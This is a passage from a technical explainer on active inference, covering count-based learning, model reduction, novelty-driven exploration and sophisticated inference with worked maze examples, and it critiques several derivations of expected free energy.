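The agent learns its A matrix by keeping a count for each pair of hidden state and observation. It gets the probabilities by dividing each count by the total for that state. If the 0.9 and 0.1 for the correct arm come from counts of 9 and 1, another visit that yields food changes the counts to 10 and 1 and raises the probability of food to 0.909. If they come from counts of 90 and 10, the same visit raises it only to 0.901. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities, which represents both the agent's estimates and how sure it is of them.

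The agent usually can't be certain which state it was in, so it divides each count according to its belief:

new count for (o, s) = old count + q(s), whenever it observes o

If the agent skips the cue, enters the left arm and finds food, it believes with probability 0.95 that the food was on the left. It adds 0.95 to the count for finding food in the left arm when the food is on the left, and 0.05 to the matching count for when the food is on the right. If it reads the cue first, it can add a whole count to one possibility instead of splitting it, including for the earlier smell. It updates the counts for the transitions in B and the starting states in D in the same way.

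Da Costa and colleagues point out that this rule has the same form as Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. They suggest that synapses store the counts, which would explain why learning is slower than perception. The counts could change continuously in their equations, but simulations update them once per trial because that takes less computation.

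If the agent could see the state, Bayes' rule would require it to add exactly one to a count. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that this is no longer true when the state is hidden. After the visit without the cue, the exact answer is a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions, one with a whole count added under "left" and one with it added under "right". The agent's rule replaces this mixture with a single distribution containing fractions of a count. The literature states that minimising free energy leads to this rule, but van Oostrum and colleagues found the published derivations incomplete and could not tell whether the claim is true.

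### Why old beliefs harden

Every observation adds to the counts and nothing reduces them, so the agent's confidence in its model keeps growing. Da Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the environment stays much the same. But suppose the arm that had food on 90% of visits starts to have it on only 10%. An agent with counts of 9 and 1 needs about 10 visits before its estimate falls to one half, and one with counts of 90 and 10 needs about 100.

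*An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) describes forgetting as a remedy. If the agent multiplies its old counts by 0.9 before each update, their total settles at no more than 10. After the change, its estimate then drops below one half in about seven visits, however long it has been in the maze. But its estimates never become more reliable than those of an agent that has seen the arm ten times.

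### Changing the structure of the model

Counting changes the numbers in a model but not its structure. An agent may also need to discover that two states in its model are the same, or that the model is missing a state. Da Costa and colleagues describe two methods for revising the structure, one that simplifies the model and one that expands it.

Bayesian model reduction tests whether a simpler model would have explained the same observations better. The agent doesn't need to go through its data again, because it can compare the two models using its current beliefs:

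ln P̃(o) − ln P(o) = ln E[P̃(A)/P(A)]

P(A) is the original prior over the model's numbers, P̃(A) is the simpler prior, and the average is taken over the agent's present belief about A. Suppose an agent starts with counts of 1 and 1 for some arm, which makes every probability of food equally plausible. In a simpler model, the arm delivers food exactly half the time. If the agent finds food on 5 of 10 visits, the observations are 2.7 times as probable under the simpler model, a gain of 1.0 nat. If it finds food on 9 of 10 visits, they are about one-ninth as probable under the simpler model, a loss of 2.2 nats, and the agent should keep the original model.

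Researchers have used this method to imitate sleep and reflection by having the agent remove redundant parts of its model between trials. It also counteracts the overconfidence that comes from endless counting.

Bayesian model expansion adds states when the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. In one version, the agent starts with spare states that predict nothing in particular. If it has only ever seen birds and then meets a cat, none of its existing states explains the observation well, so it assigns the observation to a spare state, which gradually becomes its concept of a cat. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet given a complete account of how living things build their models. In their account, preferences essential to survival, such as for a body temperature near 37 °C, stay fixed while the rest of the model changes.

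### Novelty

An agent that is still learning its model has a further reason to explore. Novelty is the amount it expects to learn about the model's numbers, as opposed to the current state:

novelty = E[D[q(A|s,o,π)‖q(A)]]

The full score is then

G = −(expected log preference) − (information gain about states) − novelty

Consider an arm with two possible observations, food and empty, and counts of 1 and 1. The agent considers every probability of food x between 0 and 1 equally plausible, so its belief has a density of 1 everywhere. After one visit with food, the density becomes 2x. The divergence between the two is

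∫₀¹ 2x ln 2x dx = ln 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats

An empty arm would change the belief by the same amount in the other direction, so the expected gain is also 0.193 nats. For other counts, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* gives a general formula. An observation with count a, out of a total N for that state, brings

1/a − 1/N + ln(N/a) + ψ(a) − ψ(N)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the logarithm for large numbers. With counts of 10 and 10 the gain is 0.024 nats. For two possible observations, novelty is roughly 1/(2N) once the counts are large, so it fades with experience.

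In both cases the agent predicts food with probability one half, and its uncertainty about the next observation is 0.693 nats. At counts of 1 and 1, it expects that observation to provide 0.193 nats of information about the odds and attributes the other 0.500 to chance. At 10 and 10, it expects only 0.024 nats of information about the odds and attributes the other 0.669 to chance.

### Two kinds of exploration in simulation

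Novelty and information gain about states can favor different actions. Schwartenbeck and colleagues separated them by simulating a rat that chose between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm that gave either a large reward or nothing. The rat did not know how often the risky arm gave the large reward. The log preferences were 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing, so the risky arm was the better choice only if it gave the large reward more than two thirds of the time.

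When the risky arm paid off half the time, the rat tried it repeatedly for about ten trials and then switched to the safe arm. When it paid off 75% of the time, the rat explored for about as long and then stayed with it. With novelty removed from the score, a rat with high precision (γ around 8) never discovered that the 75% arm was better, because its initial guess that the arm paid off half the time favoured the safe arm and it had no reason to check. A rat with low precision (γ around 1/8) entered the risky arm by accident often enough to develop a weak preference for it. Random behaviour can therefore substitute for curiosity, but only slowly. In 1,000 simulated experiments, rats that valued novelty chose the risky arm most at the start and less as they learned, while rats that explored at random showed no early preference for it.

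In a second task, the rat had to infer how often the risky arm gave a reward. The probability was either 75% or 25%, the rat knew both values, and a cue revealed which applied. When the probability changed at random from trial to trial, the rat went to the cue first almost every time and entered the risky arm only if the cue was favourable. When the probability stayed at 75%, it consulted the cue for about the first third of the 32 trials and then went directly to the risky arm.

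Finally, the researchers compared rats that each had only one of the two motives with a rat that explored at random.

| Task | Rat seeking novelty | Rat seeking information about states |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds, no cue | Learned the odds and adapted | Always chose the safe arm |
| Known odds that changed each trial, with a cue | Rarely used the cue and earned less | Used the cue every time and earned most |
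| Stable odds, with a cue | Learned by trying the risky arm | Learned from the cue |

In the task without a cue, the rat seeking information about states avoided the risky arm because its outcomes were ambiguous, while the novelty-seeking rat visited it because it did not yet know the odds. Visiting the arm to learn the odds did not help when they changed at random, since nothing the rat learned on one trial applied to the next. When the odds were stable, both rats did clearly better than the rat that explored at random.

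The researchers designed these tasks to separate the two motives, so the results show that the terms affect the score differently, not that animals or people have both motives. The results also yield a testable prediction. Someone should be drawn to an option with uncertain outcomes while its odds are unknown, and avoid the same option after learning that its outcomes are a matter of chance.

### Choosing observations that separate rival models

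*Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds a third kind of information gain, about which of several models is correct. The agent starts with a list of candidate models and uses model reduction to calculate the probability of each, given the agent's counts. It can then predict how much each possible action would change those probabilities, much as a scientist looks for an experiment for which two theories predict different results.

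The test was a game with three coloured balls. The agent could look at only one ball at a time and had to name the correct colour. If the centre ball was green, the answer was green. If it was red, the answer was the colour of the left ball, and if it was blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent's model covered everything about the game except this rule, for which it had 81 candidates. While searching for the rule, the agent did not prefer correct answers to wrong ones, since both were informative. It adopted a rule when the log odds in its favour passed 16 nats, which is odds of about nine million to one. From then on, it preferred correct answers and planned two moves ahead.

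The researchers ran 64 games with the same sequences of balls for each version of the agent. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

| What the agent valued | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information about states, parameters and models | 19.4 | 150 |
| Information about states only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| No information | About half the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

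Seeking information clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new term, information gain about models. The second agent lacked novelty as well as this term, so the difference of nine trials reflects both. The evidence for the new term alone comes from a single game, in which an agent that sought information about states and parameters but not models still could not decide between two rules after 32 trials. This fits the paper's explanation that novelty eliminates most of the bad candidate models and that the new term matters when a few good ones remain.

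In one of the 64 games, the full agent adopted the wrong rule after only six trials. If its odds of nine million to one were accurate, such an error would almost never occur, so the method probably overstates its confidence. The paper compares the mistake to the tendency of people with schizophrenia to jump to conclusions, and suggests using the game to study that tendency.

The short list of candidate rules also made the problem much easier. The game has 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and answer, and if each could be right or wrong independently, there would be 2⁴³² possible rules. The researchers reduced these to 81 by assuming that the colour of one ball determines which ball to match. An agent that had to find that assumption for itself would face a much harder problem, which the paper does not solve.

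## Planning ahead for later belief updates

An agent that scores only fixed sequences of actions chooses its first move as if it could not plan again after reading the cue. It does not score the contingent plan of reading the cue and then going to whichever arm the cue indicates. To score such a plan, the agent has to predict how each possible observation would change its beliefs.

### Two moves in the maze

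Suppose the agent has smelled food on the left, strongly prefers food (c = 2) and can make two moves. The scores below are −G without the constant that all plans share, so higher is better.

The standard method predicts each future state from the present belief. As Wei (2024) points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, these predictions leave out anything the agent will observe on the way. No action moves the food, so the belief in the left side stays frozen at 0.7. Entering the left arm scores 0.640 for expected log preference and 0.316 for information gain, and staying there for the second move scores the same again:

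left, then stay: 0.956 + 0.956 = 1.912

cue, then left: 0.611 + 0.956 = 1.567

The agent goes left. The second move adds 0.956 to both plans, so looking two moves ahead gives the same comparison as looking one move ahead, and the plans still tie at c = 0.92.

An agent that foresees its own belief updates calculates different values. After reading the cue, it will know which side the food is on, so the indicated arm will give it food with probability 0.9 and an expected log preference of (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6. If it goes left instead, the first visit will raise its belief that the food is on the left to 0.95 or lower it to 0.21. A second visit would then provide 0.073 nats of information if the belief rose and 0.253 if it fell, or 0.134 on average.

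cue, then the indicated arm: 0.611 + 1.600 = 2.211

left, then stay: 0.956 + 0.640 + 0.134 = 1.730

The frozen method makes two mistakes. It counts the same information twice, giving "cue, then left" 0.611 + 0.316 = 0.927 nats for information about the food's side, although the agent has only 0.611 nats of uncertainty to lose. It also values the move after the cue at 0.640 in log preference, when the agent will get 1.600 by choosing the arm with the food. Correcting only the double counting lowers the score of "cue, then left" further, to 0.611 + 0.640 = 1.251. Going to the cue first scores best only if the agent can use the cue's reading to choose an arm.

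### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) set out a way to score contingent plans in *Sophisticated Inference*. They borrowed the word from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about other players' beliefs. Here the agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs. The score of an action a, given the present belief b, is

G(b, a) = G₁(b, a) + Σₒ q(o|b, a) · Σₐ′ q(a′|bₒ) · G(bₒ, a′)

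G₁ is the one-step score, bₒ is the belief the agent would hold after observing o, and a′ is the action after that. For a first move to the cue, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent scores the move itself, which is worth 0.611.
2. It predicts that the cue will read left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.
3. For each reading, it uses Bayes' rule to work out the belief it would then hold. Either reading would make it certain.
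4. It scores every next move from that belief. If the cue reads left, the left arm is worth 1.6, the right arm −1.6 and staying at the cue 0.
5. It weights these scores by how likely it would be to make each move. An agent that always makes the best move gets 1.6. One that draws its moves from a softmax with a precision of 1 gets 1.235.
6. It averages over the two readings and adds the result to the 0.611 from the first step.

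The total is 2.211 for the first kind of agent and 1.846 for the second, and both are better than the total for going left. When there are more moves to plan, step 4 runs the whole procedure again for the next move, and so on until the last one. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursion to two agents, so that one agent's score also depends on what the other might observe and do.

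Friston and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rat in a T-maze with a cue that was right 95% of the time. The rat made two moves per trial for 32 trials, and after the first few trials the reward was always on the left. A rat that planned two moves ahead kept consulting the cue until trial 16, while one that planned only one move ahead stopped at trial 10. When the researchers made the cue mildly unpleasant, the two-move planner still visited it until trial 12, but the one-move planner never left the starting point.

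They also tried an 8 × 8 grid in which some squares gave mild shocks and the rat wanted to reach the centre. The rat got stuck behind a barrier of shocks when it planned one or three moves ahead, but with four it took the shortest route, which sometimes led away from the centre. This shows the value of planning further ahead, but not of anticipating new beliefs, because the rat already knew where the shocks were. A fixed plan of four moves would have worked as well.

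The recursion also matters when nothing is hidden. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves this for agents that see the state and know the transition probabilities, in the limit where they prefer only the most rewarding states. The standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise expected reward only when one move remains, because it judges a first action by adding up the exponentiated scores of all plans that begin with it, including plans the agent would abandon along the way. The recursive scheme counts only the best later actions and maximises reward over any finite number of moves. It matches backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present.

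### Containing the cost

Foresight is expensive. The table assumes four possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action.

| Moves ahead | Fixed plans | Contingent plans | Branches in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 256 | about 1.1 billion | 2,048 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 10³⁸ | 131,072 |

The recursion finds the best response to each observation separately, so it doesn't have to list the contingent plans. It only has to follow the branches of the tree, but the number of branches still grows eightfold with each extra move.

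Pruning cuts branches that seem unlikely to matter. Friston and colleagues stopped following an action or an outcome once its probability fell below 1/16. They report that their grid maze has about 10¹⁰ possible paths over four moves and 10¹⁵ over six, and that the rat usually evaluated several hundred of them in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. These totals overstate the saving because they count every combination of five actions and 64 squares at each step, even though a move can only lead to a neighbouring square. If every move succeeds, there are only 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four moves. A probability threshold is also risky, since an agent that ignores anything less likely than 1/16 will ignore a one-in-twenty chance of falling off a cliff. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes pruning by score instead, where the agent drops a plan as soon as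 its running total is much worse than the best it has found.

Tree search can also be selective from the start. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use, mostly explores the branches that have looked promising so far. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) is one of several attempts to use this kind of search in active inference.

Dynamic programming avoids solving the same problem twice. In the maze, finding food in the left arm and then finding it empty returns the agent's belief to its starting value of 0.7, and so does the reverse order. Ten visits can produce 1,024 sequences of observations but only 11 different beliefs, and the agent needs just one score for each belief. When different sequences don't lead to exactly the same beliefs, a modeller can round the beliefs. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did this for their foraging agent by placing its beliefs on a finite grid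 and calculating a score for every combination of state and belief. As the world gets more complicated, the size of the grid becomes the main limit. With 11 possible values for the belief about each yes-or-no feature, six independent features need about 1.8 million grid points.

Hierarchical models shorten the search by dividing it into levels. With four possible actions at each move, there are about 4.3 billion plans of 16 moves. If a higher level chooses four successive subgoals from four options each, and a lower level plans four moves to reach each one, the agent compares 256 sequences of subgoals and 4 × 256 sequences of moves, or 1,280 in total. The method depends on good subgoals, since the best route may not pass through any of them.

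### Three tests of fixed and contingent planning

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) compared the two kinds of planning in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They tested fixed-plan scoring, sophisticated inference and their own method, which searches for a joint belief over future states and actions by minimising a variational free energy, with extra priors that reward information. From this belief, the agent can tell what it would do in each state it might reach, without building a tree. They also tested two versions without the information terms. One was plain KL control, and the other added a correction for over-optimism, because an agent that plans by assuming it will reach its goal also tends to assume that chance will help.

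The first test was a T-maze with five locations, in which the agent could move only between neighbouring locations. Agents using any of the three methods with information terms visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Agents using the two methods without these terms never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes.

Fixed plans did as well as contingent ones here, which the researchers attribute to every move having a certain result. That can't be the whole explanation, because moves are also certain in the two-move example above, where fixed-plan scoring chooses the wrong first move. The difference is that the agent in their T-maze had preferences only about where it ended up. A detour to the cue carried no penalty, so the information term was enough to send the agent there, and it could make a new plan after reading the cue.

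The second test, the Reactivity Maze, penalizes fixed plans. The agent moves around a ring of five positions. Either of two positions could be the goal, and a cue shows which one it is. After visiting the cue, the agent lands at a random position on the ring. A control knob sets how reliably the agent moves, and at low settings it tends to fall into a safe place from which it can't leave. With the knob at maximum, the reward is 1 for ending at the goal and −1 for ending elsewhere on the ring. The reward for ending in the safe place is 0.33.

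A fixed plan has to set the distance to move after the cue in advance. Any distance will be right one time in five, for an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the safe place looks better. An agent that can wait to see where it lands before choosing the distance expects to earn 1.

| Method (200 episodes) | Visited the cue | Reached the goal | Ended in the safe place | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
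| Fixed plans | 66% | 61% | 21% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Contingent variational method | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Corrected, no information terms | 0% | 17% | 64% | 0.18 |
| KL control | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

When the fixed planner failed, it was usually because it didn't reach the cue. Once there, it could replan from wherever it landed, and its success rate is close to its rate of cue visits.

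A follow-up, *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), repeated the test over 100 episodes with a slightly smaller penalty for visiting the cue. Sophisticated inference succeeded in 95% of episodes and the variational method in 98%. Fixed plans led to the cue in 55% of episodes but succeeded in only 12%, far below the earlier 61%. The paper does not discuss this drop, but the size of the fixed plans' disadvantage seems to depend on details of the set-up.

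The follow-up also tested the variational method with its information terms intact but without contingent actions. This agent visited the cue in all 100 episodes but reached the goal in only one. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that seeking information is useless if the agent cannot plan how to use it. However, their restriction removed more than contingent actions. It made future actions and future states independent of each other, so the agent also could not represent that its position would depend on its own moves. Fixed-plan scoring keeps that dependence, so it is the fairer comparison.

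For the third test, Nuijten and colleagues used DoorKey, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room, and it sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The software for fixed plans and sophisticated inference has to list every state and observation, so neither method could run. The variational method can run because it stores a separate set of probabilities for each time step, so the storage it needs grows in proportion to the horizon. The full table the researchers had used for the much smaller T-maze needed 180,256 numbers to plan four moves.

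In DoorKey, the variational method and the corrected version without information terms both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, though the corrected version took slightly fewer steps on average (27.3 against 30.7). KL control succeeded in 4%. Information terms didn't affect the success rate because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around and had no separate cue to seek out.

### Information that pays for itself

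The failures without information terms in the first two mazes might suggest that an agent needs such a term to look for information. Decision theory has long had a different answer. In a partially observable problem, the agent's belief contains everything in its history that matters for its next choice. Planning is therefore a matter of choosing actions that lead from one belief to another, as *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) explains. The best achievable reward from a belief b is

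V(b) = maxₐ [r(b, a) + Σₒ q(o|b, a) · V(bₒ)]

where r is the expected reward of the next step. This is the same recursion as in sophisticated inference, with reward in place of G₁. It has no term for information, yet an agent that follows it will look for information whenever that leads to more reward later. Planning of this kind is called Bayes-optimal.

In Wei's framework, fixed-plan scoring amounts to planning with beliefs that never respond to observations, plus a bonus for information at each step, while Bayes-optimal planning uses beliefs that do respond and adds no bonus. The table shows how the bonus and the responsive beliefs each affect the scores in the maze over two moves. Each cell gives the score for staying left, then the score for going to the cue first.

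| What the agent uses | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log preference, frozen beliefs | 0.32 / 0.16 | 1.28 / 0.64 |
| The same plus information gain | 0.95 / 1.09 | 1.91 / 1.57 |
| Log preference, foreseen updates | 0.32 / 0.40 | 1.28 / 1.60 |
| The same plus information gain | 0.77 / 1.01 | 1.73 / 2.21 |

An agent that foresees its belief updates goes to the cue even if it cares only about food. The difference between 1.60 and 1.28 is what economists call the value of information, the extra reward that the information makes possible. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) defines it similarly, as a change in the achievable return.

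The second row shows that the bonus corrects the choice of an agent with frozen beliefs at c = 0.5, but is too small to do so at c = 2. Wei proves a general bound on how much reward the fixed planner loses, and concludes that the bonus brings it closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour. On this reading, information gain is a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

This changes what some of the earlier comparisons show. In one version of the T-maze, every fixed sequence of moves yields the same average reward, but the contingent plan "cue, then the indicated arm" yields more. Friston and colleagues describe this game as designed to confound agents that maximise expected reward, because of the equal averages, but such an agent would find the contingent plan if it planned two moves ahead.

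The agents without information terms in the experiments of Nuijten and colleagues were not Bayes-optimal planners either. In the follow-up, they planned as if their later actions could depend on which goal was correct whether or not they had visited the cue, so they had no reason to visit it. An exact planner would have gone to the cue for the reward alone, because visiting it raises the best achievable average reward in the Reactivity Maze from 0.33 to nearly 1.

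*Active inference and artificial reasoning* argues that no fixed value of states can account for curiosity. This argument does not apply to Bayes-optimal planning, which assigns values to beliefs.

### What an information term adds to a deep planner

If the agent already plans far enough ahead, the information term makes it give up more for information than it will gain from it. Suppose visiting the cue carries a penalty. At c = 2, the two-move agent that cares only about food accepts a penalty of up to 0.32 nats, and the agent that also values information accepts up to 0.48. At c = 0.5, the limits are 0.08 and 0.24. Wei warns that the bonus can distract an agent from its task in this way. The distraction matters less as preferences become stronger, because the information terms stay the same size while the food is worth more.

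Friston and colleagues think an agent should have this extra curiosity and look for information beyond what its present task requires. They gave a rat no preferred location in the grid maze and no information about where the shocks were. When it valued novelty, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Without any information term, it found a safe square and stayed there. No amount of planning would have changed that, because a rat that is already safe and has nowhere to go gains no reward from a map, though the map would help if it later acquired a goal. A rat with both curiosity and a goal learned the shortest safe route to the centre within four visits of eight moves each.

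*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) supports this division with a mathematical analysis of agents that have to learn how their actions change the world. It measures regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows from the start how the world works. It compares these agents with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores according to its uncertainty about future reward.

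When the reward stays the same, information gain does not help. The novelty bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action, but the error in its value estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, these are 0.01 and 0.1. If early bad luck makes the estimate for the best action too low, the bonus can fade before the agent corrects it, and the agent may never try that action again. Taking the square root of novelty solves this problem, but the corrected agent's guarantee is still no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI.

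The result reverses when someone chooses each new goal after seeing what the agent has learned. Bayes-UCBVI explores only as much as its current goal requires, so the next goal can be one that depends on what it hasn't explored. Over K rounds, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as K/ln K, while that of the corrected information-seeking agent grows as √K. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,090 compared with 100 for 10,000 rounds. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that this can happen without an opponent. An animal whose bodily needs change with its experience has goals that depend on its past, and so does a machine that sets its own tasks.

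## Whether one free energy can govern both stages

An information term can help an agent whether or not it follows from a deeper principle, and reinforcement learning researchers often add an exploration bonus simply because it works. Friston's group makes the stronger claim that an agent that minimises free energy has to value information, because perception and action minimise the same quantity. They do in the continuous-time version, where belief and movement both follow the slope of F. The discrete version uses F for beliefs and G for plans, so the claim depends on showing that F becomes G when the agent looks ahead.

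### The argument by contradiction

F cannot rank plans on its own. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston show that F covers the agent's beliefs about future states but contains no future observations. The future adds only a complexity term to F, the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states its transition probabilities imply. If the agent predicts by applying its B matrices, this term is zero under every plan. In the maze, F is therefore the same for the left arm, the right arm and the cue.

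To choose between plans, the agent needs a prior belief about which plans it will follow. Parr and Friston argue for a particular prior by *reductio ad absurdum*:

1. Suppose an agent minimises free energy but does not expect to choose plans that minimise it.
2. The agent infers its plan partly from this prior, so it will infer plans that do not minimise free energy.
3. It acts on the plans it infers.
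4. It is then not an agent that minimises free energy, which contradicts the first step.

The agent must therefore expect to follow plans with low free energy. Because it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to average the free energy over the observations it predicts, and researchers take the result to be the expected free energy, G.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because the claim that the agent should expect to minimise its future free energy doesn't specify which formula measures it. If several formulas could, the argument supports all of them equally.

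### Extending F directly into the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set two requirements for such a formula. It should measure how far the agent's belief after an observation lies from its model, as F does, and it should never be smaller than the expected surprise. They found a formula that meets both and called it the free energy of the future (FEF). It keeps the terms of F and averages them over predicted observations:

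FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Here p̃(o,s) is a version of the agent's model that its preferences have biased. The two formulas differ only in their first term. FEF uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, and G uses the belief it holds before. Subtracting one from the other gives

FEF(π) − G(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)] = information gain

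so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. This holds for any p̃(o,s), because that term cancels.

How an agent would behave if it minimised FEF does depend on p̃(o,s). Millidge and colleagues write it as a biased likelihood multiplied by the predicted states, p̃(o|s) · q(s|π), which gives

FEF(π) = −E[ln p̃(o|s)] + information gain

This is the familiar split of F into accuracy and complexity. The information gain now has a plus sign, so the agent tries to get what it prefers while learning as little as possible. In perception, the complexity term only stops a belief from moving further than the evidence justifies. But when the agent chooses its future observations, the same term gives it a reason to avoid evidence.

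G usually relies on a different factorisation, p̃(o,s) = p_C(o) · q(s|o,π). With this one, the agent's later belief cancels out of FEF:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p_C(o) − ln q(s|o,π)] = −E[ln p_C(o)]

The only remaining term is the negative expected log preference. Millidge and colleagues derive the same result for exact beliefs in an appendix, with an added error term for approximate ones. The direct extension of F therefore penalises information under one factorisation and gives it no weight under the other. Their main comparison exaggerates the contrast between FEF and G because it uses the first factorisation for FEF and the second for G, although FEF does not reward information under either.

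The table shows the scores in the maze after the agent has smelled food on the left, with a weak preference for food (c = 0.5). Lower scores are better. The second row uses the first factorisation in its simplest form, with the same preferences in every state.

| Score | Left arm | Right arm | Cue location |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF with p_C(o) · q(s\|o,π) | 1.288 | 1.608 | 1.448 |
| FEF with p_C(o) · q(s\|π) | 1.604 | 1.924 | 2.059 |
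| G with p_C(o) · q(s\|o,π) | 0.972 | 1.292 | 0.837 |

Only G sends the agent to the cue. In the second row the cue comes last because it is the most informative option.

Unlike F, G is not an upper bound on surprise, so it lacks the property that justified F. When beliefs are exact, G is lower than the expected surprise by the amount of the information gain. In the same example, choosing the cue instead of the left arm lowers G from 0.972 to 0.837 but raises the agent's expected surprise, measured against its preferences, from 1.288 to 1.448. Some published derivations avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's belief is the same before and after the observation. Millidge and colleagues point out that the information gain is then zero, so the assumption removes the term the derivation was meant to explain.

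They do not object to using G. As with any exploration bonus, exploring now may reduce surprise later. They suspect that a principled account of exploration would have to model several connected time steps and the learning between them. The two-move maze supports this, since foresight alone was enough to send the agent to the cue.

### A replacement that also values noise

Millidge and colleagues proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants:

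FEEF(π) = D[q(o,s|π)‖p̃(o,s)]

= −E[ln p_C(o)] − ambiguity − information gain

The agent uses an unbiased model to predict and a biased copy of it to represent its goals. Once an observation has arrived, the formula reduces to F if the two models agree about the present. Millidge and colleagues justify this condition on the grounds that an agent cannot usefully want the present to be different. The same objective could then govern both perception and planning, which G cannot do.

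They describe the ambiguity term as a second incentive to explore, beyond the information gain that FEEF shares with G. However, ambiguity and information gain add up to the entropy of the predicted observations, so with the factorisation in the formula above, the score reduces to the risk, D[q(o|π)‖p_C(o)]. In the maze at c = 0.5, this is 0.647 for the left arm and 0.837 for the cue, so the agent skips the cue. If the agent likes black and white equally, it is indifferent between a screen that flashes at random and one that shows where the food is. FEEF uses one formula for both stages but, unlike G, does not distinguish information from noise.

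### Treating future observations as hidden

Parr and Friston had already proposed a single objective in 2019, the generalised free energy. It treats an observation the agent has not yet made as one more hidden variable, about which the agent can hold a belief. Preferences become part of the generative model, as a prior over future observations, and the agent no longer needs a special prior over plans. For each future step, leaving out a normalising term that they treat as constant, the formula is

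E[ln q(o|π) + ln q(s|π) − ln p(o|s) − ln p(s|π) − ln p_C(o)]

= complexity + risk + ambiguity

where p(s|π) is the distribution of states that the transition probabilities imply. Risk and ambiguity together are G. For observations the agent has already made, preferences are flat and the expression becomes F. A single sum therefore covers the past and the future.

The information term again arises because the average E runs over states and observations jointly, while the first two terms are the logarithms of separate beliefs about each. An ordinary variational free energy would have the logarithm of the joint belief, ln q(o,s|π), in their place. The average difference is the mutual information between states and observations, which equals the information gain. With the joint belief, only complexity minus expected log preference remains, with no reward for information. The generalised free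 energy therefore subtracts the information gain, as Millidge and colleagues found that G does.

Parr and Friston say that this mismatch makes the agent seek information. They add that if the agent treated states and observations as independent throughout, its updates would be standard message passing for a model with missing data.

Parr and Friston compared the two objectives in a T-maze where the correct arm gave a reward 90% of the time. Both agents went to the cue and then to the arm it indicated, but their expectations differed. At the start, the agent using G expected to stay at the cue location after reading it. The agent using the generalised free energy expected to finish in one of the reward arms, and this belief also made it consider earlier visits to those arms slightly more likely. Parr and Friston compare this optimism to shopping for ingredients because one believes one will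 eat dinner. The drawback is that the agent's preferences partly shape the predictions it uses to compare its plans.

### Deriving G from physics

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, do not try to extend F. They start from an assumption about how large bodies interact with their surroundings. An agent is "precise" if a sufficiently detailed description of its environment determines everything it senses and does. They consider this true of people because human behaviour takes place at a scale where classical mechanics applies. For such an agent they derive

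−ln P(a|h) = D[P(s|a,h)‖P(s|h)] + E[H[P(o|s,h)]]

Here h is the agent's history, a its future actions, and s the future course of the environment. The right-hand side is risk plus ambiguity, so the agent is most likely to take the actions with the lowest G.

Even a weathervane, which calculates nothing, satisfies this formula. Suppose the wind can take four equally likely courses, three of which turn the vane west and one east. If the vane turns west, each of the three courses has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, and the divergence from the original probabilities is ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats. This equals −ln 0.75, where 0.75 is the probability of turning west. For east, both quantities are ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The formula is correct, but the "preferred" courses of the wind are simply the probable ones.

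Ambiguity is also zero in this example, as it is for any precise agent in a discrete world, because the environment fixes what the agent senses. Yet in the maze at c = 0.5, the G-minimising agent chooses the cue over the left arm because of the ambiguity term, so the derivation does not explain the term where it matters most. The equality also becomes an inequality when Da Costa and colleagues rewrite the result as information gain plus expected log preference.

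They present the generality of the result as a strength. Any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. This means G can be used to describe and compare different agents, but no observation of an agent's behaviour could then show that it doesn't minimise G.

### Four forms of G and two starting points

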